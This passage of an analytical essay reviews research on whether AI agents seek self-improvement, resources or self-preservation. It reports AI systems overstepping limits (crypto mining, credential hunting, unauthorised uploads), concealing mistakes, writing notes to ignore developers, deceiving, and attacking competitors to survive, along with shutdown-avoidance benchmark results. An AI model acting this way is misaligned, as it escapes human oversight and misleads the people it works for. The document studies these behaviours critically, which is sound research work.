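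The researchers gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025. The prompts describe situations covering six kinds of behaviour: avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and other deception. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

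| Stage of training | Instrumental answers (of 76) |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 (25.0%) |
| After comparisons | 29 (38.2%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 (46.1%) |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 (11.8%) |

In a larger model from the same family, the rate of instrumental answers also fell, from 35.5 per cent before the comparisons to 22.4 per cent at the end of reinforcement learning.

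More reinforcement learning raised the rate at first, but the final version gave fewer such answers than the version that had learned only from examples. In this case, pursuing a goal didn't steadily strengthen instrumental strategies, possibly because avoiding shutdown doesn't help a model solve a mathematics problem, so training had nothing to reinforce. An agent that trains on month-long projects might be different, because a shutdown would prevent it from earning the reward.

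The measurements are rather weak. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 68.75 per cent of answers, and on only 55 per cent at step 200, about what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 88 per cent at the end, but this doesn't confirm the fall. For both the first and last versions, the agreement rate and the average gap between the judges' scores are exactly what they would be if Gemini had scored every answer zero. In that case, agreement rose only because GPT-4o flagged fewer answers.

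The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. A model that reasons at length can run out of tokens before it reaches a plan, so if its reasoning grew longer during training, the limit alone could have lowered its later scores.

InstrumentalEval also scores text, not action. What a model writes about evading shutdown in an imagined situation might not match what it would do with real tools. Some prompts also come close to requesting the behaviour being tested, such as one that asks the model to include steps that people might not notice immediately.

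### Overlooking useful information

To improve itself without instructions, an agent first has to notice an opportunity. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents notice something much more obvious, a complete solution to their task placed where they were likely to come across it. In some tasks the solution was in a file with "solution" in its name, and in others it was available through a command documented as returning it.

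| Type of task | Agent came across the solution | Agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks such as email (AppWorld) | More than 90% | Less than 7% |

Engländer and colleagues used a language model to check the agents' reasoning in runs where they saw the solution and didn't use it. The check found no case in which an agent had rejected the solution as suspicious. Usually the agent never mentioned the solution. When the researchers put the solution directly in the instructions, the agents used it and solved many more tasks.

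Engländer and colleagues say the agents lack "environmental curiosity", but they measured something closer to information-seeking, because the solution was valuable only for the task. It was well worth seeking, since opening the file took one command and might have finished the job. An agent with a goal can therefore overlook an easy way to achieve it. This is a problem, at least for agents like these, for Omohundro's assumption that a system can predict which actions will help it. An upgrade to the agent's own code would be much harder to spot than a file named as the solution.

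On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b followed up 18 per cent of the solutions it came across when it reasoned briefly and 46 per cent when it reasoned at length. The three models in the study (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and Command A) were much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may overlook fewer solutions.

Narrow training seems to have made the agents less exploratory. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of Command A only on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks, then tested both on AppWorld. The narrowly trained version used the planted solution in 3.7 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the other. The narrowly trained version also solved more tasks when given one attempt (44.2 against 34.5 per cent) but fewer when given ten (65.8 against 69.0 per cent). This resembles the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues found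 after reinforcement learning, although here the models learned by imitating successful attempts. Similarly, agents given a special tool for editing files repaired more software but were less likely to look at the solutions they had come across.

The researchers tried three ways of training agents to follow up on unexpected discoveries, and none worked. Telling agents to explore before acting did help, and also raised their scores by about 2.6 points on the original tasks, which contained no planted solutions.

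### Tools that agents build for themselves

An agent that writes a script to speed up its own work is improving itself in a small way. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, studied how much prompting this takes. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 50 software problems and a basic agent program that could only run commands:

| Instructions | Tools per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
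| Nothing about tools | 0 | 62% |
| Told once that it could create tools | 2.92 | 64% |
| Also reminded after every step | 3.28 | 76% |

The version without instructions was the basic program, so its count of zero tools may reflect how the researchers defined a tool. The agent may still have written scripts of its own, which makes the result limited evidence that agents build tools only when people tell them to. Besides increasing the number of tools, the reminders made the agent reflect on its progress after each step, which might have helped even if it had built nothing.

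A newer model built tools much more readily. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol do 105 desktop tasks by typing commands, and gave it a folder where it could save files. The model wrote at least one reusable script or program in 89 of the tasks. In one task, it had to file an expense claim using receipts from an email account and charges from a bank account. It wrote one short script to open emails and another to search the bank's records, then used them 13 times in all.

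Suppose writing both scripts took ten commands and each use replaced three commands with one. Five uses would save the ten commands it took to write them, and 13 uses would save 26. An agent whose only goal was to file the claim would therefore have good reason to write them.

Lu and colleagues describe the tool-building as emergent, but they print only the prompt for a version of the agent that they barred from writing files. That prompt contains no request for tools, but the ordinary prompt may have encouraged the agent to build them. The agent also reused only 192 of the 776 files it created. The rest may have been just a convenient way to run a long command once.

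Agents often don't benefit from writing themselves a guide before a task. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when it needs them. Skills that people had prepared raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. When the researchers told agents to write their own, the rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills.

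*FinSkillBench* (2026) suggests a reason. Its agents had only 12 turns to work out what would be useful, write it down as a skill, load the skill and solve a financial problem. Writing the skill used up turns, and nobody checked whether its advice was right. The paper suggests such skills might still be useful if an agent could keep them for many tasks and correct them, but it didn't test this.

In many systems, the designers decide when an agent should build tools. Ren and colleagues describe some systems that create a tool when the existing ones fail and others that create tools while exploring freely. In either kind, tool-building is weak evidence of what the agent would do if its designers had left the choice open.

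### Is the thesis wrong, or are the tasks too short?

Few of these experiments gave agents a chance to become more capable in any lasting way. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources, information, cognitive self-enhancement and keeping one's options open among the goals that researchers expect agents to share. Most tests of agents with ordinary jobs measure whether the agents acquire resources or authority, or protect themselves from shutdown. These tests seldom let agents enhance themselves, partly because of how developers build agents. According to *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), most agent programs provide a fixed set of tools and don't support agents that write, check and accumulate their own abilities.

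The low rates of shortcuts could mean that the thesis is wrong about today's models. The best evidence is that the agents usually left the job unfinished when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the approved route. The shortness of the task can't explain this, because the shortcut would have helped immediately. But the rules also forbade the shortcut, so the agents may have been trying to finish while giving the rules priority. None of the eight conditions combined a blocked route with permission to use the shortcut. If agents still ignored the shortcut in that condition, it would be much harder to believe that they were looking for the best means to their goal.

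Short tasks are a more plausible explanation for the results on self-improvement. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues limited each run to 160 messages and half an hour of working time, and Yang and colleagues stopped theirs after five turns. Under the break-even condition, an agent with so little time should rarely upgrade itself, especially if it can already finish the task.

Some of the evidence on tool-building fits this explanation. In *FinSkillBench*, self-written skills weren't worth writing within 12 turns, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had up to 300 steps, wrote scripts in most of its tasks. But the two studies used different models, tasks and instructions, and the agents in *FinSkillBench* had to write skills whether or not they expected to benefit. Giving one coding agent either a single task or 500 similar ones, as proposed earlier, would separate these possible causes.

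"The task was too short" can also be used to explain away any negative result. But if agents had weeks of similar work, permission to edit their own code and enough skill to do it, and still left the code alone, that would be strong evidence against the any-goal answer.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) did let models change themselves, but as an assigned task. In 54 runs with six models, whether a model settled on a stable version of itself depended more on the model than on its objective. Claude's runs with different objectives resembled each other more than they resembled GPT-4o's runs with the same objective. If models were working out how much self-improvement their goal justified, changing the goal should have had a larger effect. Habits from training are a simpler explanation, although each company's hidden default instructions may also have contributed.

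The coding-agent test would reveal more about motive if it also compared useful changes with useless ones, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did with shortcuts. Some agents could speed up their remaining jobs by rewriting their own tools. For others, a rewrite would not affect the jobs but would reveal something new about how the tools work. An agent that wanted only to finish its work would make only the first kind of rewrite, while a curious agent would be tempted to make both.

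## Language-model agents given no task

An agent with a task may write a tool or look into something odd because doing so helps with the task. Without a task, it would have a reason to improve itself only if it were curious or if training had left it with a goal of its own.

In practice, an agent given no task still needs some text to start it, a program to keep it running and a set of tools, and it can pick up hints about what to do from any of these.

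### Projects, experiments and philosophy

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent passed a private note from each cycle to the next. The agent could store and search memories and message a human operator, who replied but let it choose its own goals. It had few other abilities and could not run code.

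In seven of the 18 runs, including all six with GPT-5 or o3, the agent gave itself a project. In four runs it experimented on its own workings, and in the other seven, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, it turned to philosophy. One Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator about complex systems. It started by reading its notes about itself instead, so it recorded the prediction as failed and planned a new test with broader categories.

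No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. One o3 agent designed a new search algorithm, modelled on ants that leave warning scents, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it traced through the code by reasoning and found four bugs. Csaky would expect a curious agent to try to get past this limit. The agent could have asked the operator for a way to run code but didn't, which is some evidence against that prediction, although ten cycles is a short time and the agent may have had no reason to think the operator could help.

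It is hard to say how spontaneous any of this was, because Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must choose what to explore. The program also restarted the agent whenever it finished, so it could not stop. The experiment therefore shows more about what models explore when told to than about whether they would explore unprompted. Szeider also used settings that make a model's output less random, so it is less surprising that some models did the same kind of thing three times.

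### Agents that wait for instructions

Agents with plainer instructions did much less. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten mostly small or older models folders of invented public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing tables or proposals for a city's budget. The records contained useful work, including reviews that still needed a decision. The prompt was "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task", or an invitation to explore and decide what to do. In 80.3 per cent of these 1,800 runs, the agent wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns or time. In 18.7 per cent, it produced a document or a task of its own choosing. When the researchers asked for a short summary instead, 86 per cent of runs produced something.

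Almost all the agents without a task read the records. But across all the runs, including those with a task, agents spent 27.3 per cent of their turns re-reading files. Nothing in a folder changed unless the agent changed it, so the re-reading can have taught the agents very little and looks more like habit than curiosity.

In about a third of the runs without a task, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so some agents that seemed idle might have done useful work after a short conversation.

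Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's study, it wrote about 83,000 characters per run. In Kozachek and Srivastava's, it produced a document or chose itself a task in 32.2 per cent of runs with public-service records and in 10.7 per cent of runs in a nearly empty folder. The two studies measured different things, but the gap between their results suggests that the prompt and the restarting program accounted for much of the activity Szeider saw.

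Agents that people use every day can be just as passive. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes assistants built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform that can wake an agent on a schedule so it can act without a message from its owner. The agents rarely acted unprompted and instead asked their owners for detailed instructions. One did so even after its owner told it to act autonomously. Technical faults may explain part of this, but the researchers saw no change after fixing them.

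Agents can also keep acting after their task is removed. In an experiment reported in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers interrupted agents partway through a task, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and left the history of earlier actions in place. The agents often carried on with ordinary actions, sometimes after remarking that the task was missing. An agent that stays active without a task may therefore just be continuing the pattern in its context.

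In other cases, the agent follows a pattern its designers supplied. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session in which an agent chose and completed its own tasks while its user was away. The agent chose them from built-in routines for checking the system and improving itself, so the session shows that it could work unsupervised but not that it had a motive of its own.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

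Unlike most of these studies, Oleg Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* tested whether models would change themselves. It gave six models the means to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, adopt or reject it, and declare that it had finished. If it never declared that, the run normally ended after 20 versions.

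In a third of the runs, the instructions said that there was no goal and that doing nothing was fine. In the rest, they told the model to make itself happier or to make itself better, and left it to decide what that meant.

| Model | Stopped with no goal | Stopped when told to become happier | Stopped when told to improve | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71.6% |
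| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3.6% |
| All models | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, whatever Stroganov told them. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs, and another of its runs still hadn't stopped when he let it continue to 101 versions. These differences between models partly hide the effect of the instruction. The four non-Claude models stopped in 9 of 12 runs with no goal, 3 of 12 when told to become happier, and 1 of 12 when told to improve, so they kept going largely because of the instruction.

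Even without a goal, every model adopted at least one new prompt. This is weak evidence of a spontaneous tendency to change, because the instructions listed modifying the prompt as an option and the tools had few other uses.

The models that always stopped also adopted the smallest share of their drafts. Claude Opus adopted 25 of 88, whereas GPT-4o adopted 243 of 252. But Gemini rejected almost half its drafts and still rarely stopped. When told to become happier, it kept inventing new characters for itself, each of which found fault with the last. For example, it replaced a "Weaver" with a "Gardener" on the grounds that a tapestry, however beautiful, does not grow.

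Stroganov tested whether the changes were improvements on a sample of the runs in which he had told models to improve. Each model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged the two answers without labels showing which prompt had produced each. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers.

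| Model | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In one run, GPT-4o rewrote itself about a hundred times but detected no difference when it judged the results. Grok once added the words "health literacy" to its prompt and described the result as a genuine step forward. GPT-5.1's prompts grew longer, but as judge it tended to pick its earlier, shorter answers. Most of Claude's wins came from its first prompt, and the six comparisons on its later changes split evenly. By this measure, the Claude models were right to stop early. But each model judged its own answers, so the audit can't show whether anyone else would have seen an improvement.

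The models were also careless about evidence. They wrote 631 notes explaining their decisions, and none mentioned that a new prompt might have looked better by chance.

Even a successful rewrite of the system prompt would be a weak form of self-improvement, because it changes how a model answers but not its weights or tools. An instruction to be better at mathematics, for example, may not make the model any better at it. The procedure for drafting and testing prompts also stayed fixed, so a better prompt did not give the model a better way to find the next one. Unlike the programs that rewrite their own code, these models had no outside test score to show when they were making no progress.

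For the same reason, a model that stops early may still have a motive to improve, because it may have judged correctly that it had little to gain. Rewriting a prompt 100 times doesn't show a strong wish to improve either, since a model might keep taking the next step for as long as the program prompts it to.

### Thirty hours on an island

An agent has more to discover in a richer world. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put 13 agents, each running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents could walk and jump, and they could carry, place or throw objects. Each agent spent 30 hours on its island. Every hour, the island reset and the agent started a new session, but its note files carried over.

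The agents stacked towers, climbed, drew pictures with the cubes and invented sports. One used the ring as a basketball hoop. Another reported juggling for 50 cycles, then checked its records, concluded that the catches were too fast to be real, and withdrew the claim.

Some of this behaviour looks much like curiosity. One agent noticed that a block flew unusually high when the agent jumped before throwing it, and guessed that the block had picked up the agent's speed. If so, a throw on the way down should do worse than a throw from the ground. The agent tried one, and the block peaked at 8.07 units, compared with 8.77 from the ground. The agent had picked the question itself, made a prediction, chosen an action to test it, and kept the result in its notes, which fits most of the conditions that Amayuelas and colleagues set for a curious language-model agent. Six of the agents discovered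 that they could throw from a jump, which the designers hadn't known their simulator allowed.

What the agents learned helped them with some tasks they had never practised. The researchers gave the same tasks to 13 new agents for comparison. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with two of the new agents. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest point of the island, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. To build more than two towers, an agent needed more than twelve blocks, which it could get by throwing the rock hard enough to create new ones. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two.

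But experience did not help the agents build a taller single tower, and some of their notes held them back. One agent wrote that jumping barely lifted it off the ground and advised itself not to waste time trying to climb. It never reached a raised platform in 30 hours, although the other agents found a way to climb by jumping. It had the same problem as an agent that never tries the better of two levers because its first estimate of that lever is too low.

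The starting instructions assigned no activity, but one of the agent's files described it as "naturally curious" and easily bored. To test the file's effect, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter prompt. These agents took up about the same range of activities. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 had the file but were much less adventurous. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and as a group they spent more of their time resting or working on their own files.

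So the description of a curious character seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient, and the choice of model mattered more. The three models also ran in different coding programs, however, so the comparison isn't perfect. Even the agents with the shorter prompt had a file for recording knowledge and techniques, which hinted that they should acquire some. A program also told them to continue whenever they stopped.

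### Agents that have to pay their way

An agent given no task may still have a goal if its survival is at stake. In Masumori and Ikegami's *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents lost energy with every step and died when it ran out. Nobody told them to survive, but when energy was scarce, some put survival ahead of an assigned task and attacked competitors.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) took this idea outside a simulation. It gave six agents access to the internet, a lasting memory and a budget that paid for each use of the language model. An agent that spent its whole budget would stop running. Over about twelve weeks, the agents wrote essays, composed music and changed how often they woke up. They also asked for tools and changes to their own software, which humans often provided.

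By contrast, none of Szeider's agents asked for anything of the kind. Survival is a goal with no end date, so the instrumental argument predicts such requests. But *OpenLife* included a background program to build missing skills or prompt a human to build them, so the push to make such requests was partly built in.

They had also changed the agents' instructions. The original prompt told each agent that it had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. After the researchers removed this, called the agents "artificial life" and made other changes, the agents acted unprompted much more often. This shows how easily instructions can raise or lower apparent initiative, although the researchers made too many changes to say which one mattered.

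None of the agents earned enough to support itself beyond its starting budget of $600, so the researchers began paying each one $15 a day. Around the twelfth week, one agent sold a book of its essays for $5. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that solves assigned problems competently is much worse at finding the problems it would need to solve to survive. A motive to improve would not help such an agent much if it couldn't work out what to improve.

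### Curiosity, imitation or trained character?

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, provide the clearest case of a model imitating its training text. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, invent tasks for itself, solve them and save notes for later runs. It looked through the files around it only when the prompt encouraged it to explore, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. Over several runs without a human, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter and several programs that tested for square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, common in such models' training text. The model solved them well but had difficulty choosing something worth doing.

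Szeider likewise attributes his agents' behaviour mainly to training on human text. People have written many stories about artificial minds that wonder what they are, and a model continuing one of those stories might write something much like what Claude Opus wrote.

The island is harder to explain this way. The agents' hearts, Christmas trees and bowling pins plainly came from human culture, but they could not have learned from any text how high a block would fly in a simulator that was new to them. Still, imitation can produce real knowledge, because a model that copies the way scientists describe an experiment has to throw the block and then sees where it goes.

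Imitation of human writing also doesn't easily explain why models differ so much. Large models learn from broadly similar text, yet GPT-5 always started a project while Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy. A more likely cause is the later training that gives each assistant its character, although none of these studies compared a model before and after that training.

Models' descriptions of themselves are little help. All six models often named curiosity as a value when they rewrote their own prompts, and Claude cut one prompt to eight words, including "Curiosity as pleasure". But GPT-4o kept describing itself in similar terms through dozens of rewrites that had no effect it could detect.

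A trained character can include real curiosity, because it doesn't matter whether the motive came from evolution, human text or a company's training. A better test is whether the motive guides what the agent does, especially when learning is dull or takes effort.

The answer affects how long improvement would last. A curious agent should keep going while there is something left to learn, and move to harder questions as the easy ones run out. An agent that imitates curious people should do well where their habits suit the situation, but may drift back to familiar activities. If curiosity is part of a trained character, developers can strengthen or weaken it, and the push to improve still comes from outside the agent, during training. Developers can train restraint in the same way, and a model trained to be satisfied with its instructions might stop improving while it still had much to gain.

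One agent on the island showed a hint of drift. It made most of its important discoveries in the first 13 hours. From hour 15 to hour 30 it laid out a different pattern each hour, including a sundial, several stars and a series of constellations. The patterns were new but gave it few new abilities. It may have lost interest in learning, or there may have been little left to learn on the island.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by adding to such a world, for example, a telescope that shows the same beautiful sky every night and a row of plain switches whose effects follow a complicated rule. An agent that imitates explorers would probably keep returning to the telescope and writing about the stars, while a curious agent should lose interest after a few nights and spend its time on the switches. Repeating the test on one model before and after its training as an assistant would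 show whether that training had produced the preference.

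## What developers and deployed systems show

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. People at the companies start this work, so it provides little evidence of what a model would do unprompted. But it shows how much of the work a model can take over when someone else sets the aim.

### How much of the research Claude leads

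Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 per cent earlier in the year. Anthropic had its own models rate the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Leading is a step beyond collaborating on this scale, and Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that an AI leads when it makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Anthropic also estimates that AI collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the research.

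In the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni (2026) writes that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research that Anthropic measured. People can set aims, check results and stop a project, but they have to leave nearly all the individual steps to software because there are too many to approve one by one. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and the company counted more than a billion decisions that month, or over 370 a second. Anthropic screens every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month.

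*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and they tentatively attribute 80 per cent of it to help from AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase.

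The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for one jump and no change in the underlying rate.

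METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Progress has not yet stalled, but this is only weak evidence that improvement can continue without curiosity, because many human researchers are involved in the work and some are presumably curious. Claude also tends to name curiosity among its values, and nobody has compared its performance on this work with that of a model trained not to be curious.

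### Choosing experiments

Directing research requires judgement about which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgement separately from coding ability. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each of the eight tasks was an AI research problem, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model had 40 hours of computing on one processor to get the best score it could. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts, at least two per task, work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

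If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the model's efficiency is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

Much of this skill amounts to estimating the value of information. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and can save computing time for experiments whose results are uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They compared the models with a naive prediction, that the score will stay where it was last time, and with the best prediction that random variation in training allows. Recent models had closed about half the gap between the naive prediction and the best possible one. A model can use such predictions to skip unnecessary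 experiments whether or not it is curious about the results.

Anthropic has tested similar judgement at difficult points in its own research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Choosing questions

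In *TasteVal*, however, someone else had chosen all eight questions. Jaffe and Sherburn say that they didn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, and that this ability may be improving more slowly.

Choosing a research question is partly the same skill as choosing an experiment, on a larger scale. A researcher who has to make language models cheaper to train can study the data or the network's design, and can compare the two by their expected benefit. But a choice of question may take years to prove right or wrong, while scoring a submission in *TasteVal* usually took less than ten minutes, so researchers have far fewer examples of such choices to learn from.

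Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested this harder case by hiding the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the model had to work out for itself what would count as progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. In almost every run, the models built their own tests, and Opus 5.0 often built them from public data chosen to resemble the hidden test. Hiding the scoring method probably made the models less efficient, but they still set themselves intermediate goals to complete the tasks.

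The models did all this without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 of the submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs with the existing literature, and it found none with a really new component. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent followed a known recipe, 72 per cent combined known methods and 8 per cent modified a known method. Forty hours of computing may be too little for invention to improve the results, in which case *TasteVal* can't show whether progress over many years needs people or machines that pursue ideas with no visible use.

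A model that picks its own research topics is not necessarily curious. When Claude chooses a research direction at Anthropic, it works within a project whose goal, set by the company, is to produce a better model. A test of whether Claude also values the knowledge itself would offer it a choice between a dull topic that promised more progress and an interesting one that promised less.

### Services and agents

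In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might clean the training data, another design a network and a third look for faults in it. Each stops when it has delivered its result. Together they can produce better services, including better versions of themselves, so the collection improves recursively even though no part of it has a drive to improve.

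In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that competition works against systems that only advise people. His economic argument is that a system that has to wait for a person to approve each step will lose to one that acts by itself, because people are slow. He also argued that learning and reasoning involve many choices, such as which data to study, which calculation to run next and when to stop, and that a system that learns to make these choices well should become more capable than one whose designers made them in advance.

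Claude's rise from about 1 per cent to 26 per cent within a few months fits Gwern's prediction, since the company handed over consequential decisions about as soon as its model could make them. In a more direct comparison in *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 4.8 both in their usual arrangement, with separate models for planning and coding, and as a single agent that did everything. Efficiency was nearly the same, at 0.84 for the divided version and 0.80 for the single agent, but the divided version cost $190 per run and the single agent $101. Part of the extra cost went on models that monitored the exchange between planner and coder. A company in a close race might well choose the single agent to save money.

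This doesn't refute Drexler's point about motives. The "want" in Gwern's title is a figure of speech, because the pressure he describes acts on the people who build and buy AI systems. They have a reason to let a system choose its own steps but no similar reason to let it choose its final goal, since a company would gain little from an agent that dropped its assignment to study something more interesting. So competition makes it less likely that each step of self-improvement will need human approval, but the push to improve still comes from the companies.

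Companies might also agree to resist competitive pressure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that companies adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text before any further training. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such an agreement can work only while people decide when to train the next model.

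### Overstepping a task

Some agents have gone beyond their assignments when no one was testing for it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from researchers at Alibaba, describes a case from the training of a coding agent called ROME. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from its training servers, and the researchers traced it to the agent. ROME had opened a connection to an outside machine and had used some of the processors provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was in its instructions or necessary for its tasks.

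The researchers called this an instrumental side effect of training an agent to use tools. That description seems to overstate the support for the instrumental argument. Mining would help with a task only if the agent could spend the proceeds on something the task needed. It also took processors away from ROME's own training, so if anything it slowed the agent's improvement. Trial and error during training, or imitation of the many similar attacks people have described online, would explain the behaviour at least as well.

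OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra provides better evidence of overstepping for the sake of a task. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision in September 2026, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its remit in pursuit of a task. An agent like this seems to put too much weight on finishing its work, which gives it a reason to take extra access or authority whenever that helps. It would have a reason to increase its own abilities only if the work were long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort.

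Earlier that month, OpenAI had published six reports of similar behaviour with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. All six cases occurred during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, so they don't show how often customers' agents do such things. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, and Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describe what the models did:

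| What the models did | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|
| Looked for other people's leaked credentials, then invented the data they couldn't find | Data that the task required |
| Uploaded files to public websites without asking | A citation or a search result for the answer |
| Shared a workbook through public websites, despite an instruction to use only local files | A way to work with other agents |
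| Used an internal software store as a message board | Answers and help from other agents |
| Wrote notes telling themselves to conceal mistakes | Less scrutiny |
| Wrote notes telling themselves to ignore the developer's messages | Fewer constraints |

In the first four rows, the models tried to get something they could use for their current task. This matches the controlled tests, in which agents took permitted shortcuts almost only when doing so helped with the task. The message board came closest to increasing ability, because an agent could use it to get answers it had not worked out alone. If such a board lasted from one task to the next, it could serve as a shared memory.

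The notes about ignoring developers are a kind of self-modification, because the model wrote them into the summaries that would guide its later work. OpenAI found 27 summaries with such notes. In one, the model wrote that it did not answer to companies or governments. Freedom from constraints would be useful for many goals, so the instrumental argument can explain the notes. But they also resemble the prompts people write to get chatbots to break their rules, which the model could have copied from its training text. Either way, the model was trying to change whom it obeyed, and nothing in the notes would have made it more capable.

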